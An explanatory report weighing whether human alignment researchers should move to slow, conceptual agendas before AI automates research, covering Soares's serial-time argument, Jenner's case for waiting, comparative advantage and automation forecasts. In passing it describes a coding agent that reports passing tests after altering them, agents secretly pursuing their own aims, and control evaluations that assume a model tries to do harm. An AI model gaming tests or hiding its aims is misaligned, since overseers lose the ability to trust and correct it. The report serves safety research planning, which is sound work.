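# Whether human alignment researchers should move to hard-to-parallelize agendas before AI automation

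## The choice facing alignment researchers, and the terms used to argue it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. As of late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) write much of the code and run many of the experiments at the leading AI companies, and those companies want them to do far more. Alignment researchers therefore have to decide how to spend the years before AI can do most of their work, and they disagree.

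Suppose an interpretability researcher expects AI to do most of her job within three years. She studies the inner workings of neural networks to find out how they produce their answers. She spends her week writing code, running experiments on a model, reading the results and deciding what to try next, and AI agents already do a good share of the coding. She could carry on, and get through more experiments than before with the agents' help. She could leave the experiments to them and take up a theoretical question that needs years of thought, such as what it means for a network to have a goal. Or she could work on checking the agents, which means finding out how anyone would know that ten thousand machine-written interpretability results are right. If she switches, learning a new specialty might take up one of her three years.

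Interpretability is one of several research agendas. Behavioural evaluations test what a model does, for instance by giving it a chance to cheat on a coding task and counting how often it does. Scalable oversight is the search for ways that weaker supervisors can judge the work of stronger AI systems. In one proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what agents, goals and optimization are, meant to make alignment a well-posed problem. One project in this area tried to work out how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about logical facts, such as a mathematical claim that nobody has proved or refuted.

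### Dividing work and checking it

Work is parallelizable when many workers can divide it among themselves and so finish sooner. A hundred behavioural evaluations are parallelizable because a hundred teams, or a hundred copies of one agent, can build one each. In serial work, each step waits for the one before, so the job takes a minimum amount of calendar time however many people join, although faster workers can shorten it. A theoretical programme is closer to serial if nobody can state its second question before someone has answered the first.

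Research can also be sorted by how people evaluate it, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* In some fields, researchers can measure progress with a clear number. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they can test ideas with experiments or check them with mathematics. In the remaining fields, which include philosophy and forecasting the far future, they rely mainly on thinking and argument. Empirical alignment research is alignment work that people check mainly by running experiments on AI systems. Conceptual alignment research is work that they check mainly by thinking, because neither experiment nor formal proof settles it.

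Under this definition, whether an idea is conceptual depends on how it can be checked, regardless of the kind of talent that produced it. Carlsmith points out that relativity, a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, falls outside his category because predictions and mathematics could test it. By the same rule, a theorem in agent foundations is only partly conceptual. Anyone competent can check the proof, but people can still dispute whether the theorem's definition of "agent" describes the systems they worry about. Research can also change category over time. Carlsmith gives the example of early discussion of AI systems that deceive their trainers, which was almost pure argument until models became capable enough for people to test the hypotheses experimentally.

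Whether research is serial is a separate question from whether it is conceptual. Ten critics can look for holes in ten parts of a safety argument at the same time, so that conceptual work is parallelizable. Training experiments are empirical, but they are serial when each run starts from the result of the last.

### Scores, judgement and precise questions

An outcome-gradable problem is a research problem whose results a machine can score by an agreed measure, as a stopwatch scores a sprint. The term comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They set AI agents to work on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves: train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, and see how close it comes to the performance it would have reached with correct answers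 to learn from. The measure is the "performance gap recovered". If $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $c$ the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers, and $s$ the accuracy it reaches with the weak teacher, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}.$$

With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a student that reaches 75%, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the weak supervision. Wen and colleagues say that most of today's alignment research has no such score.

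Tasks that lack a score fall on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Fuzzy tasks aren't always hard to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exact criteria for deciding.

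The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Job interviewers, for example, may keep preferring the candidates who talk well to those who would do the job well. More practice doesn't remove that error, and neither does a second interviewer with the same weakness. Their examples from alignment include judging what a test on a safe, weak model implies about a dangerous, strong one, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. They think such tasks are more common in alignment than in research on making AI more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model and look at its benchmark result, but an alignment researcher can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does.

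Formalization turns a vague concern into a precise question that someone can test or prove. For example, "Is the bridge safe?" becomes "Will this span carry forty tonnes in a gale?" The weak-to-strong problem came about this way, when researchers turned a worry about supervising smarter machines into something they could score. Once a formalization exists, agents can work on the problem in bulk. But the precise question may leave out part of the original worry, and deciding whether it does again takes judgement. A bridge that can carry forty tonnes can still rust through.

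### The developers' plans

Several AI developers intend to have AI systems do alignment research. They describe a progression from assisting researchers to carrying out delegated projects, which some researchers expect to end in a handoff of the research to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early stages at one company. From 2023 to 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, while people still set the goals. The document gives the date "20XX?" for the stage at which AI would build its own successors.

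OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". From here on, this report uses "automated alignment researcher" to mean an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. OpenAI's own account leaves the amount of human help unsettled. When the company first announced the goal, The Decoder reported a plan for a "fully autonomous" researcher, whereas the September statement has the system working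 under human supervision.

According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind's approach treats automated alignment research as a supporting tool, whereas OpenAI's strategy puts automation at the centre. DeepMind's approach dates from 2025, but Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for the company's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still call the paper that sets it out the best place to read about the team's overall vision.

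Developers want to automate safety research mainly for speed. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI is beginning to build itself and that safety research has to keep pace. Carlsmith explains the underlying worry that humans will run out of time if AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems while making them safe still depends on a small number of slow humans.

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI research and development it delegates to AI, using a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and at AL5 in none of it. Anthropic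 made these measurements itself, and they cover all of its AI research, of which alignment is a small part. In one sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development.

Handoff is the point at which people pass primary responsibility for alignment research to AI systems. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues outline in order to criticize, people first build agents that can do empirical work and confirm that these agents aren't secretly pursuing aims of their own. The agents then help produce the safety evidence for each new generation, and people hand over once the agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. Carlsmith uses the word more strictly, for the moment when humans no longer play any meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. He separates this from the arrival of AI that matches the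 best human researchers, since AI could reach that level while people still supervise its work and can intervene.

Forecasts of when AI will automate alignment research often rest on a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives horizons of about four minutes for the company's best model of March 2024 and twelve hours for a model two years later, with a doubling roughly every four months. Those horizons are for software tasks, and it is far from obvious how the same scale would apply to a theoretical question that a person might think about for three years.

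### The positions, and the facts behind them

Researchers have given four main answers to the question of what people should do in the meantime:

- People should move now to slow conceptual problems, either because those need the most calendar time or because AI will take them over last.
- People should instead make automated research reliable, so that AI systems can do the conceptual work as well and others have reason to trust the result.
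- The field should shift part of its effort towards slow problems and keep the rest where it is.
- People should begin theoretical work that they may never finish, and leave it in a state from which AI systems can complete it.

Carlsmith's reasoning supports making automation reliable. He expects automated empirical research to help greatly with automating conceptual research, though he declines to argue for a particular balance between the two. The people building the automation sometimes sound closer to advising researchers to move. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that researchers have time for "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". But a vague bet isn't necessarily slow, so their remark doesn't imply that the interpretability researcher should spend three years on the nature of goals.

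What she should do depends on three factual questions. One is what AI automates first. If AI automates running experiments first, her present skills will lose value early, while her judgement will keep its value for longer. This fits Anthropic's account of its own work, in which Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing goals.

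Another question is how soon afterwards AI will be able to do conceptual work. Anthropic says humans have the advantage in research taste and judgement only "for now", and suggests that taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, because people are poor at evaluating it, but he also allows that it could be easier to automate than experimental science because it doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish.

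The last is whether slow projects can produce useful results in the time available. Suppose that agents take over interpretability experiments in 2028 and theory in 2029. A researcher who moves from interpretability to theory then gains one extra year in which her work is hard to replace, and she may spend that year learning the field. If agents don't take over theory until 2040, the move looks much better, provided that nobody builds the systems she is worried about before her theory is ready to use.

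## The argument from calendar time

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, quantified the idea that alignment needs years that extra researchers can't replace. He was answering researchers who defended their work on making AI more capable by saying that their results helped alignment even more than capabilities. Soares thought most of them were doing more harm than good, because they were using up time that alignment research would need later.

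As an illustration, Soares supposed that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought it more realistic to picture 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join. Four people could work on these in parallel and finish in year 25.

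If AGI is 26 years away, the field finishes with a year to spare. If someone brings AGI forward by two years, all four slow pieces are still a year from completion when it arrives. Soares adds that this holds even if the field completes all 900 person-years of divisible research in exchange for the two years.

A little arithmetic shows where the force of the example comes from. With $N$ competent people, the time $T$ needed to finish obeys

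$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{1000}{N},\ 25\right).$$

Adding people brings the finish date closer until there are 40. At that point, four people take the slow pieces and the other 36 complete the remaining 900 person-years of work in the same 25 years. Adding more people after that doesn't change the date. The split between 900 and 100 matters little, since a single 25-year piece would impose the same limit as four. What matters is how long the longest chain of steps takes compared with the years remaining. If it took ten years, losing two years out of 26 would do no harm, and a researcher who gave up those two years in exchange for 900 person-years of finished work would be much better off.

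So the argument depends on whether alignment contains a chain that long. Soares didn't offer his figures as estimates, and he said his real picture was more complicated. But he expected serial time to be a key resource, and he thought 25 years was fast for the kind of progress he had in mind.

### Why some research might take decades

Soares's clearest example of divisible work is what he called "AI psychologizing". If people built fairly comprehensible AI systems and good tools for looking inside them, many researchers could each study a different part of how such a system thinks, though he doubted that the field would get this far. His clearest example of serial work is developing a theory of minds and optimization, or just finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that research divides better the closer it is to observing how present systems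 behave, and worse the more it depends on a good theoretical framework.

Interpretability work is partly parallelizable. Many people can catalogue the components of a neural network at once, but only after someone has worked out what should count as a component. If that answer is wrong, they may have to redo the catalogue, and they can't start until someone notices the mistake.

Soares bases his view that frameworks take decades on the history of mathematics and physics. In his reading, a field often grows up around concepts that are subtly wrong. The people who built those concepts have the skill to see the remaining problems, but they are used to looking at things in one way. Their students learn the flawed framework young, and some of them are skilled enough to see what is wrong with it and fresh enough to replace it. In the worst case, each round of improvement needs a new generation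 of researchers. Soares sees this pattern in analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, the field can't fit them into five years, no matter how large and well funded it becomes when AGI is close. He also cites Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as work that seems to need somebody to withdraw for several years and rethink the basic concepts.

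Quantum physics fits this story only in part. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and the modern theory arrived in 1925 and 1926, partly through Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac, who weren't born when Planck started. But Erwin Schrödinger, who produced an equivalent theory at about the same time, was 38. Once the new framework existed, physicists in several cities extended it within a couple of years. A slow quarter-century followed by rapid progress roughly matches Soares's model, but we can't conclude much from a handful of famous cases, because conceptual problems that a competent group solved in eighteen months tend to be forgotten.

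### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares also says that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack": adding another strong researcher doesn't make an existing project go much faster, because strong newcomers tend to start directions of their own. On this view, hiring ten alignment theorists gets you ten theories, each in its early stages, rather than one theory much sooner.

This obstacle is different from a long chain of steps, because a problem might be divisible in principle even if the available people won't divide it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* helps explain what goes wrong. Two factories with the same equipment make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that produce the same paper add nothing beyond what one would. More researchers help only if they can split the research into different useful tasks, work on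 them at the same time, and combine the results. Soares's theorists manage the first two, but their results don't fit together because each of them started from a different idea of what the problem is.

The podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) has some evidence on both sides. Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that some of his colleagues had started from debate between AI systems and others from amplification, which breaks a hard question into easier ones that a person with AI assistance can answer. As they tried things out, he said, the two groups' experiments became increasingly similar, as did OpenAI's and DeepMind's thinking. He also listed three kinds of work that suit different people: conceptual thinking about alignment, experiments on human reasoning, and building machine learning systems.

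That looks a lot like stacking, but Christiano thought the field was still far from a normal academic discipline, with less common sense and no mature method that everyone expected to make progress. The convergence he described came from people running experiments, whereas Soares's complaint is mostly about theorists. This suggests that researchers with different starting points can begin to add to each other's work once they have something to build and test, though Soares may well be right about them before then.

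Another possibility is that the field has been small. Suppose the chance that two competent researchers share enough of an outlook to speed each other up is one in 500. Ten researchers make 45 possible pairs, so there is only about a 9% chance that at least one pair is compatible. A hundred researchers make 4,950 pairs, of which about ten should be compatible. The one-in-500 figure is invented, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of researchers. So if a few dozen theorists have mostly worked separately, that is weaker evidence than it seems about what several hundred would do, provided they can find one another.

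### Many attempts in place of many years

Even if researchers never combine their work, having more of them might help in a simpler way. Fund a hundred small teams to attack the same conceptual problem independently, and expect nearly all of them to fail. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Soares could reply that these are a hundred separate attempts at a 25-year task, so if only 24 years remain, none of them can succeed. The argument for many attempts also assumes that they are independent, which they won't be if every team learned the same mistaken framework from the same teachers.

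The 25 years might be mostly spent waiting for someone to stumble on the right idea, which is a matter of luck. If a lone researcher has the same small chance of finding it each year, and the average wait is 25 years, then ten independent researchers cut the average wait to two and a half years. Or the years might be mostly labour, spent learning the existing framework, working within it until it fails, and building its replacement. Ten people who each have 25 years of that work ahead of them will all finish in about 25 years. Soares's account of generations implies that the years are mostly labour. The history of famous breakthroughs can't easily settle the question, because we see when the winner finished but rarely how many others were trying.

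Researchers could also shorten the work itself. A theorist who would spend a week working out unfamiliar mathematics could get the answer from an on-call expert in an hour. Assistants could take over administration and literature searches. This help wouldn't split the central problem among more people, but if a third of those 25 years goes on things other than thinking about that problem, eliminating that other work would save over eight years. In Soares's example, a difference of one year is enough to decide the outcome.

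### Mathematics or engineering

Soares's examples of serial work come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial kinds of work people do. Engineering is less serial, and governments at war have greatly sped up the development of technology by spending and hiring more. If alignment resembles engineering, a late influx of talent and money could achieve a great deal.

Soares's defenders answer that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet. Engineers need to know roughly what a solution would look like, and Soares's defenders think nobody knows, even in principle, what aligning a very capable AI would involve. They agree that once someone finds the right framework, a huge number of engineers could work in parallel to implement it and make small improvements. The Manhattan Project is a fair example, since physicists had discovered nuclear fission several years before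 it began.

This answer is stronger for the theory of agents than for alignment as a whole. Parts of alignment, such as the weak-to-strong problem, have already become engineering problems without a general theory of minds. Researchers still disagree about whether those parts are enough, or whether these more precise problems leave out the difficulty that Soares cares about.

A related objection is that people may not be able to identify the right serial work in advance. They may learn which theoretical questions matter only from the results of experiments that can be divided among many researchers. A theorist could easily spend ten years on a concept that a month of experiments would have shown to be useless. That is a reason to run some experiments early, though the theory still takes just as long once somebody has chosen the right question.

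### Whether AI itself is easier to divide

An older version of the argument compares the two kinds of research directly. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that slower economic growth might improve humanity's prospects. ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI", his term for AI with goals that are good for people.) He thought the most likely reason for failure was the "total serial research depth" needed for a theory of AI that improves itself while keeping its goals stable. He thought developers of unfriendly AI could assemble it from many separate pieces and rely more on computing power, so faster growth would speed up dangerous AI more than safety work. He wanted the deadline to fall in 2055 rather than 2035. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to his post, restates the central premise: safety work depends more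 than work on unfriendly AI does on insights that build on one another.

Readers of the post disputed this premise. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that is naturally serial, and that mathematicians have opened up new areas quickly as a result. Another found it more plausible that progress in computer chips was serially limited than that safety research was. The semiconductor industry already had so much money that it had probably used up the gains from adding more, whereas safety research had hardly any. If so, faster growth might help safety more than AI, at least for a while.

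The broadest objection, in a comment that appears to be Christiano's, was that the argument relied on a very long list of claims. The commenter thought that none of them was more than 50% likely, that the chance of all being true was below 1%, and that even if they were all true, faster growth would do little harm. Yudkowsky replied that a long list of steps can make almost anything look improbable, including a moon landing. He said such lists mislead because some steps turn out to be unnecessary and others become likely once the earlier ones hold. He gave odds of between two to one and four to one that friendly AI has insight-heavy problems that are hard to divide. He conceded that this was the main weak point of his case, but thought the opposite claim, that safety research is easier to divide than AI research, was even weaker.

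Soares's version of the argument doesn't strictly need the comparison, because he takes the date of AGI as given. But the comparison matters for his advice to capabilities researchers. AI development may also have a longest chain of serial work. If so, a researcher working on a divisible part outside that chain doesn't bring AGI closer, and so takes no time away from alignment. Soares would presumably answer that AGI needs so few new insights that nearly any contribution brings it closer. One could doubt that empirical claim about AI while accepting everything he says about alignment.

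In a 2019 interview, Christiano valued time quite differently. He thought that speeding up all AI work was roughly neutral for the long term, since it brings forward both the problems and the work on them. Asked about people who take ordinary machine learning jobs before moving into alignment, he compared two worlds, one of which has twice as many people working on AI, half of whom care about the long-term outcome. He called that a good trade and said its main downside was the loss of time to think about alignment. He made no argument about which research is easier to parallelize.

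This is almost exactly the trade that Soares rejects, more people for less time. They seem to disagree mostly about how much theory is necessary. Christiano hoped for a full understanding on paper, but he thought people might also get by without one, by testing systems hard and fixing what went wrong. Even if that failed completely, he gave a better than one-in-three chance that things would turn out well because people held back from deploying AI. He had once thought that an AI must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term, but by 2019 he thought it might be enough for people to stay informed and able to correct its course. If he was right, the field may succeed without finishing some of Soares's 25-year pieces. In 2019 he put the overall chance of losing most of the value of the future at about 10%. Soares was far more pessimistic, and time for theory is worth much more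 if you expect improvised methods to fail.

### From speeding up AI to choosing a research topic

Soares was trying to persuade people not to bring AGI closer. Going from that argument to telling an interpretability researcher to take up theory requires several further steps, and he didn't take all of them. He thought agent foundations deserved far more effort than it was getting, but he guessed it wouldn't work and said explicitly that he wasn't telling everyone to do it.

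Soares's advice doesn't follow automatically from his own model. The slow pieces are slow because extra people don't speed them up. Once each of the four has somebody competent working on it, a fifth theorist contributes nothing and would do more good on the 900 person-years of other work. She should move to a slow piece only if nobody is working on it, or if the theorists are making independent guesses, so that one more guess is worth having. Soares's remark that the area is neglected supplies the missing premise, but it is a claim about how many people were working on theory in 2022, and it can stop being true as people move.

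The model also counts only human person-years. Soares compares what a few people can do in a long time with what many people can do in a short time, and AI systems arrive only at the end. If agents can do a large part of the 900 person-years of work, the humans who would have done it are free, but the 25-year chains take just as long unless AI can shorten those too. The arithmetic doesn't show which kind of work AI will learn to do first, so anyone using it to decide where human researchers should go has to assume that AI will take over the divisible work well before the serial work.

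## The argument from automation: do now what AI will do last

In early 2024 Erik Jenner, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a short note in which he worried that he was doing his research at the wrong time. He worked on interpretability and on mechanistic anomaly detection, which *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) describes as flagging when an AI produces outputs for "unusual reasons". For example, a coding agent normally reports that its tests passed because the code works. If it one day gives the same report because it has altered the tests, something different has happened inside the model. A good detector would flag this even if nobody could explain what had changed.

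Jenner thought future AI could probably do at least part of this work. He also thought it quite plausible that people could safely use the first AGI systems able to do it, even if nobody had done the work beforehand. If both are true, he concluded, people should wait to do the work until AI can speed it up a lot.

The argument fails if either premise does. If AI will speed up some work but people can't trust the AI until that work is finished, they have to do it slowly themselves. And if AI won't speed up the work, they gain nothing by waiting.

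The premise about speed looks stronger than it did in 2024. In May, Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that engineers and researchers were delegating larger and larger pieces of their work to AI, and that AI was getting good at the core experimental skills of AI research. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems, but few people on any side of this debate dispute the direction of change.

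The premise about safety is harder to judge. People might run an early AGI in a closed environment, watch what it does and use its results without understanding how it works. But in the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, people must first confirm that the agents aren't secretly pursuing aims of their own. If that check requires interpretability, the interpretability work has to be done before it.

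Researchers can also wait too long, as Aaron Scher argued when discussing whether to save money now for AI labour later. He thinks humanity very probably loses control if AI systems do research with no people involved before anyone has aligned them well, so by then "either the crucial alignment work was already done, or we lose". Jenner's plan therefore depends on a period in which AI greatly speeds up research while people still direct it. Five years would be plenty for the work Jenner wanted to postpone, but six months might not be enough.

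### What to do in the meantime

One of the two better uses of the present that Jenner suggested is developing less speculative techniques for using early AGI safely, such as control evaluations as the research group Redwood describes them. In a control evaluation, testers assume that a model may be trying to do harm and check whether the safeguards around it would stop it. This is experimental work, and agents can help with much of it, but people need the results before they start relying on early AGI. So accepting Jenner's argument doesn't commit anyone to theory, and an interpretability researcher who agrees with both premises might run different experiments instead.

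He also suggests work that early AI won't speed up much but that people will need in order to align later systems. Ideally, this work would be hard to automate safely, and finishing it would let AI do much of the further safety work. His example is deciding what counts as a good explanation in interpretability.

Causal scrubbing can test a proposed explanation of how a network works. For a small network that judges whether the brackets in a string balance, the explanation might be that one component keeps a running count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. Researchers run the network on one string, but replace that component's activity with its activity on a different string that has the same count. If the explanation is right, the swap shouldn't affect the network's performance. A related approach, causal abstraction, compares the effect of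 changing a quantity in the explanation with the effect of changing the matching part of the network. Jenner co-wrote a comparison of these methods in 2023. Once researchers have a test they trust, agents can propose thousands of explanations and score each one. Without a test, people would have to judge those explanations mostly by how convincing they sound.

A bad definition could easily make things worse. In comments that followed his note, Jenner questioned whether sparse autoencoders give short explanations of what a network does. A sparse autoencoder re-describes a network's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. The number of active features is a poor measure of how short an explanation is. Jenner pointed out that with enough features, you could have only one active at a time, which clearly wouldn't help. An agent that researchers reward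 for using few active features might find this useless solution overnight. Jenner wasn't convinced that people had even a good intuitive grasp of what the "parts" of a network should be, or what it means for one to be "active". Until somebody works that out, large numbers of agents will mostly produce high scores that don't reflect better explanations.

### A worked example of comparative advantage

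Economists use comparative advantage to decide who should do which job when one party is better at nearly everything. Suppose that in a year a human researcher can produce 4 empirical results or 2 conceptual ones, while a team of AI agents can produce 40 empirical results or 2 conceptual ones.

If the human spends the year on conceptual work, she produces 2 conceptual results instead of 4 empirical ones, so she gives up 2 empirical results for each conceptual one. The AI team would give up 20. The human should therefore do the conceptual work, even though she is no better at it than the AI team. Together they then produce 40 empirical results and 2 conceptual ones. If they swap jobs, they produce 4 empirical results and 2 conceptual ones.

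Now suppose that the AI team improves until it can produce 40 results of either kind a year. For each conceptual result, the team gives up 1 empirical result, while the human still gives up 2, so the human should go back to experiments, even though the team is ten times as productive at them. Say the field needs 20 conceptual results that year. If the human runs experiments, the team can produce all 20 in half a year and spend the other half on experiments, and together they produce 24 empirical results. If she works on concepts, she produces 2 conceptual results and the team produces 18, which leaves the team time for 22 empirical results.

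Write $h_E$ and $h_C$ for the human's yearly output of empirical and conceptual results, and $a_E$ and $a_C$ for the AI team's. The human should do conceptual work when

$$\frac{h_E}{h_C} < \frac{a_E}{a_C}.$$

Only the ratio of conceptual to empirical output matters, so if the AI team becomes ten times as good at both kinds of work, the human should stay in conceptual research. If the team's empirical output stays at 40, her comparative advantage shifts to empirical work once the team can produce more than 20 conceptual results a year. So a forecast that AI will improve at conceptual research isn't enough to show that people should leave it. They also need to know how fast AI is improving at other kinds of work.

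The researcher doesn't need to be especially good at theory either. Suppose she has three years and spends one of them learning the new specialty. She then gives up 12 empirical results to produce 4 conceptual ones, or 3 empirical results for each conceptual one, which is still far fewer than the 20 the AI team would give up. Even if she produced only one conceptual result every four years, she would give up 16 empirical results for it.

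The same numbers support Jenner's view that some work could wait. The AI team can reproduce a year of the human's experiments in a tenth of the time, about five weeks. If the agents arrive next year, she can spend this year on concepts and leave the experiments to them. She loses little by waiting, provided that nobody needs the experiments sooner.

This argument depends on AI labour being scarce. The AI team gives up experiments to do conceptual work only because it can't do both at once. If the field could start a second team for free, AI could produce conceptual results without running fewer experiments, and the human would choose the work where one more result was worth most. Scarcity is a reasonable assumption for now, because agents need computing power and safety work gets only a small share of Anthropic's. But companies could choose to raise that share.

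The example also treats every result as reliable, whoever produced it. If somebody has to check the agents' 40 results before anyone can use them, checking is a third job the human could do.

People and AI may not need to divide the work by field. *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding than everywhere else?* argues that extrapolating towards AI that does whole research projects alone is the wrong way to forecast progress in AI research. On this view, people and AI should for now work on the same research, combining their different strengths so that researchers get feedback sooner. The ratios may well differ more between two tasks in one interpretability project than between interpretability and agent foundations.

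### Forecasting the order, task by task

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Demitri Africa tried to predict which tasks AI would take over first. He wrote for a team deciding what to research and fund, and drew on internal evidence from the AI Security Institute, which suggests he worked there. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, he is now a research scientist at Resolution, where he studies the character and motivations of AI systems.

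Africa thinks that five properties of a task determine how quickly AI will automate it:

- how cheaply people can check the result
- how precisely someone has specified the task
- how soon an attempt shows whether it worked
- how many examples of similar work AI can train on
- how many fields of knowledge the task combines

Training a sparse autoencoder on a given layer with given settings does well on all five properties, while deciding what evidence would show that a model isn't scheming does badly on nearly all of them. Because the properties tend to occur together, Africa sorts research into four categories.

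| Kind of work | Examples from alignment | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Training a sparse autoencoder to order; running a standard set of tests on a new model | Near-full automation for most tasks within 6–12 months, so by March 2027 |
| Open-ended technical work within a domain | Working out what a feature represents; designing a new test for sycophancy | AI can take over open-ended experiments by mid-2027 if the recent trend holds, but not the full research cycle |
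| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain from AI as a sparring partner; no step change within 18 months, so before about September 2027 |
| Conceptual and strategic judgement | Choosing which threats to work on; judging whether a plan for automated alignment would work | Probably last; no substantial automation within 18 months |

His dates for open-ended work come from time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation. He started from a horizon of about 14.5 hours, though he suspected this was too high, and assumed it would double every 129 days. That gave him about two days by October 2026 and four to five days by April 2027, so he concluded that week-long tasks would be feasible by mid-2027. But these figures assume 24-hour days, and a time horizon counts hours of skilled human work. Two 24-hour days are 48 hours, which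 is more than a normal working week. On his own assumptions, agents would reach week-long tasks around October 2026, several months earlier than he said.

But longer horizons may not be enough for open-ended work. Africa cites Google DeepMind's research on debate, which he says has moved slowly even though the team is very strong and has access to automation. The researchers ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as the tendency of the AI systems serving as a jury to make correlated judgements, which removes much of the benefit of using several.

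He also expected AI's ability in well-scoped mathematics and theory to lag 6–12 months behind its ability in empirical machine learning, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics soon cast doubt on that estimate. His evidence was that the best models scored about 50% on both the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. That is weak evidence for any particular lag, because the scores depend on how difficult each test was designed to be.

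Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "Thin!" and asks whether anyone knows of a good benchmark. His evidence on strategic judgement is mostly that nobody has claimed to have automated it. One person he heard from thought AI's opinions might be at least as good as people's by the end of 2026, which he considered highly speculative.

Africa says three of his team's five research agendas explicitly report that they haven't found the right precise questions, which gives him a reason to favour formalization whatever AI does in 2028. If that is holding them up, another person running experiments won't help much today. AI can suggest twenty ways to formalize a concern, but someone still has to recognise which one captures what people were worried about.

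Good judgement also becomes more valuable when researchers can run more experiments. Suppose one researcher's ideas work one time in five and another's work one time in twenty. If each runs 20 experiments a year, they get 4 successes and 1. If AI lets each run 200, they get 40 and 10. The better judge's lead grows from 3 successes to 30, even though that researcher's judgement hasn't improved.

Africa therefore advised funders to stop paying for capacity to run specified experiments, and to fund open-ended technical work and formalization instead. He wanted his own team to focus on formalization and strategic judgement, and to build tools for handing execution to AI. He also wanted to hire many more researchers with good taste, though he had low confidence in that recommendation.

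He lists several ways the forecast could fail suddenly. Better methods of checking alignment claims could turn formalization into open-ended work of the kind AI is already learning to do. Or taste might turn out to be a search process that only feels like intuition to the people who have it. Either would move the field towards the version of the worked example in which AI produces 40 results of each kind.

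Even if AI automates strategic judgement last, people may not need much of it. Africa reports that Carlsmith thinks people could verify a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) through several independent lines of evidence. If so, the field mostly has to collect and weigh technical evidence. Africa thinks strategic judgement is very important if Carlsmith is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give some reason to doubt him. They worry that many pieces of evidence will share the same assumptions and so won't be independent.

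### Ranking whole fields

Someone moving into technical AI safety in 2026 used a simpler method to rank ten fields by how soon they expected AI to automate the entire research process. They scored each field out of five for how easily people can verify its results and how strong an incentive leading AI companies have to automate it. Scalable oversight came first, with 3 for verifiability and 5 for incentive, because automating the other fields depends on it. Interpretability came second with 5 and 4, and agent foundations came last with 1 for each.

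Anyone following the rule "do what AI will do last" would choose agent foundations. The author instead leans towards technical governance, evaluations and field building, which rank sixth to eighth, and calls them "safer bets". The author had also enjoyed a recent training programme and wanted to do research in all ten fields. This is a reasonable way to pick a career, but it shows that the order of automation isn't enough to choose a field, since it doesn't indicate which field matters most or who would be good at it. One reader remarked that the hardest parts of alignment to automate also seem to be the most important.

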